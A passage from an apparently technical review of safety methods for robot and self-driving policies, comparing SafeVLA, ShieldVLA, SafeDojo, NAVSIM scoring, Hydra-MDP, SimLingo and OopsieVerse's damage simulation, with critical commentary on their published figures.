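Zhang and colleagues set the budget relative to FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting policy for task success alone. On ObjNav, FLaRe's cost settled at 11.6 per rollout, and SafeVLA's budget was 20% of that, about 2.3. The multiplier started at only 0.001, but it can rise quickly because SafeVLA's costs are counts of violations and can be large. At the published rate of 0.035, a policy with FLaRe's cost would raise the multiplier by about 0.32 in one update. Average cost usually fell below the budget within the first million of 15 million training steps, and most of the later training optimized for task success.

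The table gives success rates in percent and the average cost per rollout in houses that the policies had not seen in training.

| Training | ObjNav success | ObjNav cost | PickUp success | PickUp cost | Fetch success | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0 | 13.50 | 86.0 | 10.29 | 14.0 | 13.97 |
| FLaRe, task reward only | 82.2 | 12.36 | 91.2 | 7.08 | 60.5 | 43.36 |
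| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0 | 4.76 | 91.8 | 7.50 | 45.0 | 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 | 1.85 | 92.8 | 0.37 | 63.7 | 8.08 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks is 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate is 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The fixed penalty did worse on both measures. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier. This is good evidence for the method in simulation, although the Fetch result is less certain because another table in the paper gives that cost as 8.98. That would put SafeVLA slightly over its budget of 20% of FLaRe's cost, which is about 8.7 on Fetch, while the other figure is within it.

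SafeVLA improves on FLaRe mostly by bumping into things less often. Violations of the corner and blind-spot rules account for 96% of FLaRe's total cost of 12.01, and SafeVLA reduces their combined cost from 11.52 to 1.63. Contact with dangerous equipment is rare under both methods, but its cost is higher for SafeVLA (0.065) than for FLaRe (0.020). Every violation counts as 1, so a robot that stops scraping doorframes can cut its total cost sharply while handling gas canisters no better than before. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and recommend weighting violations by severity in future work.

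The budget also applies only during training. When the researchers changed the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 1.85 to 3.10 on ObjNav, above the budget, and to 15.34 on Fetch. Both costs were still far below FLaRe's in normal scenes.

The SafeVLA paper also tested the policies on tasks that were almost impossible to complete. FLaRe's policy kept colliding and reached an average cost of 71.68, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA's policy often moved little once it found no way forward. That is sensible behaviour, but a robot that barely moves will have a low cost regardless of what it has learned about obstacles. The paper also argues that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it completes the task, citing a correlation of −0.18 between cost and success. It dismisses this correlation because the p-value of 0.014 is above a 1% threshold,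 though it is below the more common 5% threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the PickUp task on a real two-armed robot and describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation. They don't report how many trials they ran or how many collisions occurred. The real system relied on separate pretrained models to convert camera images into object positions. They say the next step is wider testing on physical robots.

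### What an average leaves out

A limit on average cost permits serious accidents if they are rare. For example, if 95 of 100 rollouts have no violations and the other five have 40 each, the average is 2, which is within SafeVLA's limit for ObjNav. The first version of SafeVLA states a stricter aim, zero cost in every rollout, but says that reinforcement learning cannot solve that problem directly and limits the average instead.

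Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that this compromise leaves occasional but critical violations and can make the policy too cautious, because the penalty influences training even when the robot is in no danger. Their tests of SafeVLA support the first point. On its navigation task, they measured an average cost of 1.82, almost the same as in the original paper, but only 59% of rollouts reached the goal without a violation. The original paper reports that 86.5% reached the goal, with or without a violation. If the two trained policies behave alike, more than a quarter of all rollouts reached the goal with at least one violation, even though the average cost was within budget.

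ShieldVLA replaces the sum of costs with a question about the worst moment still to come. Let ℓ(t) be a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe at step t and negative during a violation. The value of a state s is

V(s) = max over policies of [min over t of γᵗ·ℓ(t)].

V is the worst margin the robot would have from here on if it acted as safely as possible. If a robot is driving toward a wall too fast to brake in time, V is already negative, even though the current margin may still be positive. Because V takes the worst margin rather than the average, a long stretch of safe steps cannot compensate for one collision.

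A network learns to estimate this value for each action. Where the estimate is well above zero, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, training ignores the reward and pushes the policy toward actions with a higher safety value. ShieldVLA still uses the average cost of recent rollouts. The push toward safety strengthens as that cost rises and weakens as it falls, through the same kind of update as a Lagrange multiplier. After training, the policy runs without a guard. Because the network's estimates can be wrong, Tayal and Nambi report measured violations and do not claim a guarantee.

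The method needs a margin for every camera image, and labelling images by hand would take too long. Tayal and Nambi instead use Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model, to rate each image from 0 to 1 on several questions. For general navigation, the questions are how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is moving toward it (4), whether the robot is touching it (5), how much of it is hidden (2), and how much room there is to manoeuvre (3). A program adds the weighted ratings, then fits a simple statistical model that converts the total into a margin.

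That last step still needs a yes-or-no safety label for each rollout. The program copies the label to every image in the rollout, so the harmless opening seconds of a run that ends in a crash count as unsafe. The fitting can still work if dangerous images get higher scores on average. The vision-language model removes the need to label each step, but something still has to detect that a violation happened. A simulator already labels every step, so the approach would save the most work on real robots, where Tayal and Nambi haven't yet tried it.

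ShieldVLA was also trained with yes-or-no collision labels instead of the scores. Each cell below gives the safe success rate and then the average cost per rollout.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA, collision labels | ShieldVLA, model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22%, 2.66 | not tested | 32%, 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34%, 14.6 | 31%, 2.80 | 54%, 6.90 |
| SafeVLA's navigation task | 59%, 1.82 | 65%, 1.60 | 68%, 1.44 |
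| SafeVLA's Fetch task | 34%, 8.98 | 60%, 7.14 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34%, 13.4 | 25%, 1.20 | 45%, 3.50 |

With the model's scores, ShieldVLA beats SafeVLA on every task, and safe success rises by 13 percentage points on average. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the figures in their table give about 47% if each task counts equally, or 55% if the costs are first added up across tasks.

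The middle column is more informative about simulated labels. Plain collision labels brought cost below SafeVLA's on all four tasks where Tayal and Nambi tried them, and on two tasks the cost was less than half of that achieved with the model's graded scores. Safe success on the TurtleBot and the arm was lower with plain labels than with graded scores, probably because a yes-or-no label shows the network where a collision happened but not how close the robot came on other occasions, so the policy keeps too far away to finish its task. On Fetch, however, the plain labels gave the higher safe success rate.

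Tayal and Nambi also tested a version on the TurtleBot that kept the value network and the scores but replaced the switch between the two kinds of training with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. Cost rose only from 6.90 to 7.80, still about half of SafeVLA's, while safe success fell from 54% to 33%. The estimate of future danger seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the switch for most of the gain in success. ShieldVLA still averages more than five violations per rollout on Fetch, so it reduces but doesn't eliminate the residual violations it was designed to address.

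### From a simulated contact to an imagined one

SafeVLA's policy learns from accidents it has in a simulator. In *SafeDojo*, the accidents happen in a world model, which learns to predict what the robot will observe after a given sequence of actions. The simulator supplies a fixed set of examples at the start, and the policy then practises on predicted video.

The examples come from SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that *VLSA* (2025) introduced. It adds obstacles to LIBERO, in which a simulated Franka arm performs tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or orange juice in a basket. SafeLIBERO has four suites of four tasks each. Spatial varies where the object starts, Goal varies where it should go, Object varies which object to move, and Long requires two placements in a row. At Level I, the obstacle stands close to the target object. At Level II, it stands farther away but on the path the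 arm would naturally take.

SafeDojo starts with 1,500 simulated trajectories for each suite, 750 with a collision and 750 without. It checks the simulator's contacts at every step and labels the step 1 if the obstacle was touched and 0 otherwise. Any false or missed collisions in these labels carry over into everything trained on them.

The researchers first use the trajectories to train the world model, which they adapted from Wan 2.2, a general video generator. Given the current scene and the next eight actions, the model predicts the next eight frames. To generate a longer rollout, it continues from its own predictions, so small errors can build up. The researchers prepare it for imperfect input by occasionally freezing the video during training.

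The step labels are then used to train a contact predictor, a small network with about a million parameters. It takes the next eight actions and the world model's compressed representation of the current scene, and outputs a probability of contact for each action. Each label covers only the step where contact happens (H = 1 in the terms used earlier for assigning blame), but the network predicts contact up to eight steps ahead. On held-out data, its AUROC ranges from 0.913 on the Long suite to 0.970 on Spatial. A second network estimates from each predicted frame whether the robot has completed the task.

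Training the policy now needs no further contact in the simulator. From one starting scene, the policy proposes 16 rollouts, and the world model imagines each of them. The task reward of a rollout is the average of its success scores. Its cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16, where p₁ is the highest probability, p₂ the second highest, and so on.

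Averaging over every step would hide short collisions. For example, if the predictor gives a contact probability of 0.9 for eight steps of a 240-step rollout and 0.02 for the rest, the average over all steps is about 0.05, which is well under the budget of 0.2, while the average over the 16 riskiest steps is 0.46.

A policy could still briefly knock the obstacle in every rollout and stay within budget. If the predictor is certain of contact on three steps and of no contact on the others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. The selected policies had a mean predicted cost of 0.101, and the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the original constraint would hold in use.

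To update the policy, SafeDojo compares the 16 rollouts with one another. It expresses each reward and each cost as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean, and calculates

score = reward − λ·cost.

Training makes actions from rollouts with a positive score more likely. With λ at 0.2, a rollout one standard deviation above average in reward and two above average in cost scores 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so its actions would become more likely even though it is one of the riskiest rollouts in the group. Its score would be negative only if λ exceeded 0.5.

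### SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO

*SafeDojo* compares methods that all start from the same policy, a version of the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA's method continues training the policy in the simulator with a collision cost. WMPO trains it in a world model for task success only. AEGIS, the method proposed in *VLSA*, corrects the policy's actions at run time without retraining it. *VLSA* justifies AEGIS by arguing that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a boundary once the robot is moving.

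All learned methods were trained only on Level I, so Level II shows how they handle unfamiliar obstacle positions. The violation rates below are averages of per-task results, and all values are percentages.

| Method | Success, Level I | Violation rate, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Success, Level II | Violation rate, Level II | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 52.1 | 29.4 | 43.4 |
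| AEGIS | 32.4 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 |
| WMPO | 60.6 | 35.6 | 44.9 | 55.8 | 31.8 | 46.1 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 28.8 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 24.1 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 27.3 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 26.3 | 49.6 |

The policy trained only on safe demonstrations (first row) still collided in more than a third of Level I rollouts. SafeDojo has the highest safe success rate on Level I, about eight percentage points above SafeVLA. On Level II, its lead is 0.125 points. The published percentages suggest 50 rollouts per task, or 800 per level, so the Level II lead would be a single rollout.

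On Level I, SafeDojo collides almost as often as SafeVLA, with violation rates of 27.3% and 28.8% respectively, but it completes more tasks (64.5% against 54.3%). Under either method, about 17% of successful rollouts involve a collision. SafeDojo's contacts are shorter, averaging 11 steps per rollout compared with 16 for SafeVLA. On Level II, SafeDojo collides slightly more often than SafeVLA. The results show that a policy can learn to avoid obstacles about as well from imagined collisions as from simulated ones.

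AEGIS has by far the lowest violation rate, but much of that low rate comes from rollouts that achieve nothing. For example, it had no collisions when placing a white mug and a chocolate pudding at Level I, but it also never completed the task. It did collide elsewhere, although it is designed to enforce a hard limit. *SafeDojo* explains that this type of filter needs precise geometry and well-calibrated cameras.

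Averages also hide large differences between tasks. At Level I, SafeDojo's policies collided in 4% of rollouts when the task was to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, but in 66% when it was to move a chocolate pudding into a basket. SafeDojo's overall advantage may come partly from training a separate policy for each of the 16 tasks. WMPO also used a separate policy for each task, but at least one other baseline, WoVR, used one policy for a whole suite.

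The tests of individual components all use one Level I task, in which the robot moves a bowl onto a plate from a spot between the plate and a small dish. With λ starting at 0.3, the complete method had a safe success rate of 48%. Removing the contact predictor lowered this to 38%, which indicates that the safety label contributes something beyond practice at the task. Keeping λ fixed gave 46%, a difference of one rollout if there were 50. When the predictor received the world model's future frames as well as the current scene, the rate was 50%, so the future frames seem to add little.

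The starting value of λ mattered more than any of this. Safe success was 38% with a start of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Updates during training are supposed to correct a poor starting value, but because costs lie between 0 and 1, each update can raise λ by at most 0.04 or lower it by at most 0.01. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and λ would need at least 40 to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The researchers chose 0.2 for their main experiments, where the result for this task is also 58%. They therefore seem to have tuned the starting value on one of the tasks in the final comparison.

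World-model training reduces the number of collisions needed. Training a SafeVLA policy for the Spatial suite took 4,282 unsafe simulated trajectories, 5.7 times SafeDojo's 750. But simulated collisions are easy to produce, while SafeDojo needed 32 large graphics processors to train its policies on imagined video. The reduction would matter far more if the unsafe examples had to come from a real robot.

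### Five tasks on a real robot

The researchers also tested the methods with real Franka arms on five tasks: moving a bowl to a plate, picking out an apple from several objects, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with two arms. In each task, they placed a box on the path between the object and its destination. To adapt to the real setting, SafeDojo mixed its simulated data with 50 collision-free real demonstrations per task, so all the unsafe examples it learned from were simulated.

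Each method had ten trials per task, or 50 in all.

| Method | Trials completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10 | 5 |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

WoVR, another method that trains in a world model without a safety cost, completed nearly as many trials as SafeDojo but touched the box in two-thirds of them, while SafeDojo did so in three of 38. SafeVLA, which also trained with a collision cost, touched the box in two of its 20 completed trials. SafeVLA and SafeDojo differ in many ways, but both learned from simulated labels to avoid collisions, and this seems to have carried over to the real robot.

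There were so few trials that a single one changes the result on any task by ten percentage points, and *SafeDojo* itself recommends caution. The obstacle was always a box, so the trials don't show how the policy would treat a glass, a cable or a hand. The results also leave out contacts during failed trials, so SafeDojo's violation rate on the real robot could be anywhere from 6%, if the robot touched the box in none of its 12 failed trials, to 30%, if it did in all of them. Like Habitat's collision flag, the label doesn't record how hard the contact was.

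## Driving: labelling actions the vehicle did not take

SafeDojo labelled only the actions that the arm carried out in simulation. Self-driving car researchers can get unsafe examples from drives in which nothing went wrong. They take one recorded moment, propose thousands of possible next actions for the car, simulate each for a few seconds, and give each a safety label. If the recording shows a driver following a van at a steady distance, a program can also label what would have happened if the car had sped up, swerved left or braked hard.

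This takes little compute because the simulation is very simple. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name for driving policies, reduces each scene to a map seen from above, with a box for every vehicle, pedestrian and obstacle. A candidate is a planned trajectory for the next four seconds. A controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it, and a basic model of a car's motion moves the car's box ten times a second. All other road users repeat the movements they made in the recording. The policy receives camera images only at the start, so the simulator doesn't have to render what the cameras would have shown along a path the car never took.

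### Thousands of candidates per scene

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which won the first NAVSIM competition, used this kind of simulation to produce training labels. It sampled 700,000 trajectories from a large set of recorded drives, clustered them into 8,192 groups, and kept the centre of each group as a candidate. Every scene gets the same candidates, but one that is harmless on an empty road may cause a crash in a queue of traffic, so each candidate has to be simulated in each scene to label it.

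NAVSIM's training set has about 103,000 scenes, which gives roughly 840 million labelled candidates. According to the scores for the recorded drives in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), the human drivers caused no collision in any of these scenes, so every collision label in the set belongs to an action that the driver did not take.

### Why a collision multiplies the score

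NAVSIM gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions for which the car is at fault | 1 for none, 0.5 for one with a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 0 |
| DAC | Whether every corner of the car stays on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
| EP | Progress along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve | 0 to 1 |
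| TTC | Whether the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and heading | 1 or 0 |
| C | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits | 1 or 0 |

Suppose a van ahead brakes suddenly. The values below are hypothetical, for three candidates that all stay on the road.

| Candidate | NC | EP | TTC | C | Weighted average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
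| Slows early | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Makes an emergency stop | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 = 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Drives into the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 0 |

Before the penalty, driving into the van scores far higher than the emergency stop because it is smooth and covers more ground. Subtracting 0.3 for the collision would still leave it at 0.28, ahead of the stop at 0.08. Multiplying by zero brings the score to zero, so no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a crash. To guarantee the same, a subtracted penalty would have to be at least 1, the highest possible average.

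Like the collision labels in Habitat and SafeDojo, NC doesn't depend on how hard the impact is.

### Learning to predict the labels

The program that computes these scores uses the recorded positions of all road users, which a car on the road doesn't have. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict each candidate's scores from camera images and laser scans, much as SafeDojo's contact predictor does for proposed arm movements. For a label y and a prediction s, the training loss is

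loss = −[y·ln s + (1 − y)·ln(1 − s)].

If a candidate collides with a car (y = 0 for NC), the loss is 2.30 when the network predicts 0.9 and 0.11 when it predicts 0.1. The network also learns how closely each candidate matches what the human driver did.

On the road, the system picks the candidate with the best combined prediction. Its selection rule is a sum of logarithms, which amounts to choosing the highest value of

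H^a × NC^b × DAC^c × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)^d,

where H is the predicted match with the human driver. The researchers searched for the best exponents and typically found values of 0.01 to 0.1 for a, 0.1 to 1 for b and c, and 1 to 10 for d. These small exponents weaken the veto. If the network predicts an NC of 0.01, so that a collision looks almost certain, an exponent of 1 multiplies the candidate's value by 0.01, but an exponent of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.63. In principle, good predicted progress could then outweigh the collision.

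The table gives results on NAVSIM's test scenes for versions with 8,192 candidates. Higher is better, and 100 is the maximum.

| What the network learned | NC | DAC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match human drivers only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Also the total score of each candidate | 97.5 | 88.9 | 80.2 |
| Also the separate scores, without progress | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned exponents | 98.1 | 96.1 | 85.7 |
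| The same, with progress added | 98.3 | 96.0 | 86.5 |

The simulated labels helped mostly by keeping the car on the road. Points lost for leaving the road fell from 10.9 to 4.0, while points lost for collisions fell from 2.8 to 1.7. Each part of the score also needed its own label. A network that learned only the total score did slightly worse than one that only copied human drivers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the total's irregular distribution. A total of zero could mean that the candidate hit a cyclist or that it clipped a kerb.

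In a version with 4,096 candidates, the researchers also tried applying rules while driving, using the objects that the network had detected. This raised the human-matching policy's score only from 79.7 to 79.9, while learning from the simulated labels raised it to 82.6. Rules applied while driving are limited by the accuracy of the car's detections, whereas the training labels came from the recorded positions.

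*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averaged columns like these. For the last row of the table, doing so would give 83.9 instead of 86.5, because one bad candidate often loses points on several terms at once.

These gains are partly circular because the network learned to predict the scores of the same simulator that was used to test it. If the simulator wrongly reports collisions in a certain kind of scene, a network that learns to avoid those false collisions will score higher on the test.

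### Teaching a policy when to refuse

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used labels for untaken actions to connect driving with language. SimLingo is a VLA that drives from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. Ordinary demonstrations are poor training data for following instructions. If every image of a red light comes with the instruction to stop and a recording of the car stopping, the policy can learn to stop from the image alone.

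The researchers' remedy, which they call Action Dreaming, pairs one image with several instructions and a different action for each. A program loads the saved positions and speeds in a scene and generates new trajectories in five ways:

- To speed up, it keeps the recorded steering and sets the accelerator at random above 50%.
- To slow down, it releases the accelerator and brakes.
- To reach a target speed, it picks any value from 0 to 35 m/s and follows the original path.
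- To change lanes, it shifts the path into another lane, which may be an oncoming lane, a parking lane or the pavement.
- To drive at an object, it picks something at least 3 m ahead and within 15 m of the route, bends the path to meet it, and calculates the speed needed to arrive at the right time.

A simple model of the car's motion then simulates each trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program checks for collisions and traffic violations. Each trajectory receives a safe or unsafe flag and a sentence stating whether the car may follow the instruction and, if not, why.

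Half of the training samples are recorded expert driving, and the other half are these generated trajectories. A switch in the prompt determines whether the policy should reject unsafe instructions. In half of the generated samples the switch is on, and the policy has to produce the trajectory that matches the instruction even if it ends in a crash. In the other half the switch is off, and the policy has to follow instructions labelled safe and reject those labelled unsafe. For example, the policy should respond to "Drive into the parked van" with a trajectory that hits the van when the switch is on, and reject the instruction when it is off.

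With the switch on, SimLingo followed 72.96% of instructions in a town it had not seen in training. A version trained only on CARLA's own navigation commands averaged 24.52% over the five kinds of instruction, although the paper's text gives 28.22%. The success rate measures how often the policy follows instructions, including instructions to steer toward objects. Renz and colleagues don't report how often the policy, with the switch off, refuses unsafe instructions or wrongly refuses safe ones, so the part of the training that relies on the safety label is untested.

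Training on the extra data did not make normal driving worse. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, the model completed 67.3% of routes without a violation when trained with the generated trajectories and 64.9% when trained without them. Both figures vary by about two points between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Traffic that cannot react

Hydra-MDP and SimLingo both assume that other road users would have moved exactly as they did in the recording. This is a reasonable approximation for candidate actions close to what the driver did. It becomes less reliable as the candidates differ more from the driver's action, and unsafe examples often differ the most.

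A replay can produce a false collision because the car behind does not react to the candidate action. In a hypothetical case, a car drives at 10 m/s with another car 12 m behind it at the same speed. The candidate action is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops the car after 2 seconds and 10 m. In the replay, the car behind continues at 10 m/s and hits the stationary car 0.2 seconds later. A real driver who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would travel 20 m and stop 2 m short. A plain collision check would label the braking unsafe, and a policy like SimLingo might learn from that label to refuse a harmless request to slow down.

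The simulator can miss a collision in the same way. Suppose the self-driving car is in the middle lane, and a driver in the right lane is stuck behind a slow lorry. In the recording, the driver can't move over because the self-driving car is alongside. In the candidate action, the self-driving car drops back for two seconds, which opens a gap, and then accelerates to close it. Many drivers would have started to pull into the gap. The replayed driver stays behind the lorry, so the simulator reports no contact and labels the candidate safe.

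NAVSIM deals with the first problem by counting only at-fault collisions. Dauner and colleagues list three kinds: the car hits something stationary, the car's front hits anything, or the car's side touches something while the car is in an intersection or straddling lanes. Collisions while the car is standing still don't count, and neither do most hits from behind. The braking candidate above would therefore keep an NC of 1. The description of SimLingo's collision check includes no such exemption.

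The rule removes real collisions along with false ones. If the gap in the braking example were 6 m instead of 12 m, even the attentive driver behind would have hit the car, but NC would still be 1. The time-to-collision term also leaves out some collisions, such as those with a vehicle behind. Training on these labels therefore does little to teach a policy to check behind before braking, and *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the scene behind the vehicle receives little importance.

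In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman criticizes a similar habit in reports of real accidents. After two of its robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip, one company blamed the vehicle for being "improperly" positioned. It later issued a recall to fix the fault. Koopman mainly objects to companies assigning the blame themselves. A rule written in advance leaves less room for excuses, but it still excludes crashes that a more careful driver could have avoided.

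At-fault rules also cannot correct a misplaced box. Across NAVSIM's unfiltered recordings, the human drivers' trajectories score only 99.4 out of 100 for collisions. Dauner and colleagues say that low scores for human drivers often come from false collisions with misplaced boxes, or from overestimating the car's size, which puts its corners off the road. They removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. This removes scenes where a misplaced box lies on the driver's path. If the box is a metre to the side, the scene stays in the data, and candidates that pass through that spot receive a false collision label.

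### Letting the traffic react

One defence of replayed traffic is that it hardly changes which policies look best. NAVSIM scored 151 driving policies with its four-second test and compared the results with closed-loop simulation, where the policy keeps replanning as the scene changes. It ran the closed-loop simulation once with replayed traffic and once with cars that react. The four-second scores agreed with the closed-loop scores about equally well in both cases. The paper suggests this may be because the two kinds of traffic are about equally difficult.

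This supports using replayed traffic to rank policies, but it is much weaker evidence that replayed traffic produces accurate training labels. A ranking averages results over hundreds of scenes, and errors can cancel out or affect all policies alike. Training uses each label separately, so a mislabelled candidate is still a wrong example even if the average is right.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version of NAVSIM. Other vehicles now react to the self-driving car through the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, while pedestrians and other road users still repeat their recorded movements. The test also has a second stage, which starts four seconds later from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver ended up, as well as further forward or back. The researchers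 render the camera images for these positions in advance.

The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores, with more weight on starting points close to where the policy's own plan ended. For example, suppose a policy scores 0.9 in the first stage. In the second stage, it scores 1 from a starting point with weight 0.7 and 0 from one with weight 0.3, where it crashes. Its final score is 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.63.

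Reactive cars prevent the false collision described above, because the car behind would brake. The other collision is still missed because the simulated cars keep to the centre of their lanes, so the driver behind the lorry would never take the gap. The formula can also create new missed collisions. It leaves out a human driver's reaction delay, so a candidate that cuts in sharply may look safe only because the simulated car behind brakes sooner than a person could.

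For 83 policies, the two-stage scores correlated with closed-loop scores at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. That is a real improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reactive traffic, and the closed-loop scores also come from a simulator. Cao and colleagues explicitly do not claim a correlation with real vehicles' performance.

The second stage exposes collisions that the first one misses. DrivoR, the system introduced in *Driving on Registers* (2026), scored 94.6 on the original NAVSIM test with added simulated training data, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. It scored 54.5 on the new test's leaderboard in March 2026, but the two totals aren't comparable because the new test has harder scenes and more rules. Its collision score on the new test was 99.1 out of 100 from the recorded starting points and 92.3 from the shifted ones.

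Poor image quality doesn't seem to be the main cause of such drops. When Cao and colleagues tested an older policy on rendered versions of the original views, its score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, but it fell to 44.2 when the starting points also shifted. Policies trained on good human driving have had few examples of a car already half out of its lane. Hydra-MDP's labels don't fill this gap, because all of its candidates start from the human driver's actual position.

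*Learning to Drive via Real-World Simulation at Scale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates training data by altering the car's path in recorded scenes, letting the surrounding traffic react, and rendering the new camera views. It then generates a feasible trajectory from each new position for the policy to imitate. These trajectories give the policy examples of good driving from bad positions, whereas Hydra-MDP labels bad actions that start from good positions.

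Replayed traffic is still used for training. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its training rewards from NAVSIM's scores and simulates each planned trajectory against the recorded traffic.

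## Scoring damage instead of contact: OopsieVerse

A driving simulator can treat nearly any contact with another road user as a failure, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its work, and bumping into the wrong object often does no harm. To put a cereal box on a crowded shelf, a robot may have to push something aside, which is harmless if it's a bag of flour but may break a wineglass. A list of permitted contacts doesn't solve the problem. A robot has to touch an egg to pick it up, so an engineer would permit contact between the fingers and the egg, and the collision rule would then not flag the fingers crushing it.

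*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026) scores the damage a contact would cause instead of the contact itself. Its DamageSim add-on estimates damage in two existing household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Its task set, OopsieBench, has 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa. In most of them, the robot can reach the goal either by a shortcut that risks damage or by a more careful route.

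### From force to lost health

DamageSim gives each link (a rigid part of an object or robot) a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall. An object's health is that of its most damaged link, so a cabinet with a ruined door counts as ruined even if the rest is intact. Health doesn't affect the simulated physics, so a wineglass with a health of 0 keeps its shape, and the robot can still put it on the shelf unless the user has chosen to end the rollout when health reaches 0.

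To calculate mechanical damage, DamageSim reads the contact forces on a link and the link's acceleration at every physics step. It splits each force into a part along the direction of acceleration and a part at right angles to it. It then adds up the sizes of each kind of part over all contacts, which gives F∥ (along) and F⊥ (across). A large F∥ suggests a blow, because a blow changes how the object moves. A large F⊥ suggests squeezing or pressing. The two totals combine into a load,

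load = α·F∥ + β·F⊥,

where the user chooses α and β for each object. A paper cup, for example, survives a drop better than a squeeze, so it would have a higher β than α. The health lost in that step is

damage = Λ·max(load − E, 0),

where E is the load the object can bear unharmed and Λ sets how fast it loses health above that.

The formula adds the magnitudes of forces, so opposite pushes don't cancel as they do in a link's total force. If two fingers squeeze an egg with 10 N each, the squeeze adds 20 N to F∥ when it is parallel to the acceleration, or to F⊥ when it is perpendicular.

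In this example with invented numbers, a gripper bumps an egg with a force of 25 N, which has components of 20 N along the acceleration and 15 N across it. It later bumps a pan in the same way. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 for both objects, the load on each is 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 26.

| Object | Threshold E | Scale Λ | Load above threshold | Health lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
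| Pan | 150 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the load lasts for three steps, the egg's health falls from 100 to 4, and a fourth step would bring it to 0. The pan's health stays at 100 however long the load lasts, but a contact rule would give both bumps the same label.

The formula only roughly approximates real breakage, and splitting the force by direction can produce odd results. For a wineglass, Balaji and colleagues set α = 1, β = 0.5 and E = 15. If two fingers grip the glass with 10 N each and the arm starts to lift it straight up, the squeeze is perpendicular to the acceleration and adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 to the load, which is below the threshold. If the arm starts to move sideways, in line with the fingers, the same squeeze is parallel to the acceleration and adds 20, so the glass breaks. The grip on a real glass would be almost the same in both cases. When an object is nearly still, tiny movements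 determine the direction of its acceleration and therefore how DamageSim classifies the force.

The published formula also has no term for the length of a physics step. If a simulator runs twice as many steps per second, a steady load above the threshold does twice as much damage in the same time. A user who changes the step length would have to adjust Λ.

### Heat, liquid and hand-set thresholds

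The formulas for heat and liquid work the same way. An object loses health for every degree its temperature is outside its limits, and for every simulated fluid particle touching it beyond a set number. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and then loses 5 points per extra particle, so 30 particles remove 50 points per step and ruin it in two steps. Only OmniGibson, which simulates temperature and liquids, supports these two kinds of damage.

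Everything depends on the values that people assign to each object. The table gives some of the mechanical values that Balaji and colleagues used.

| Object | α | β | Threshold E | Scale Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Microwave | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |
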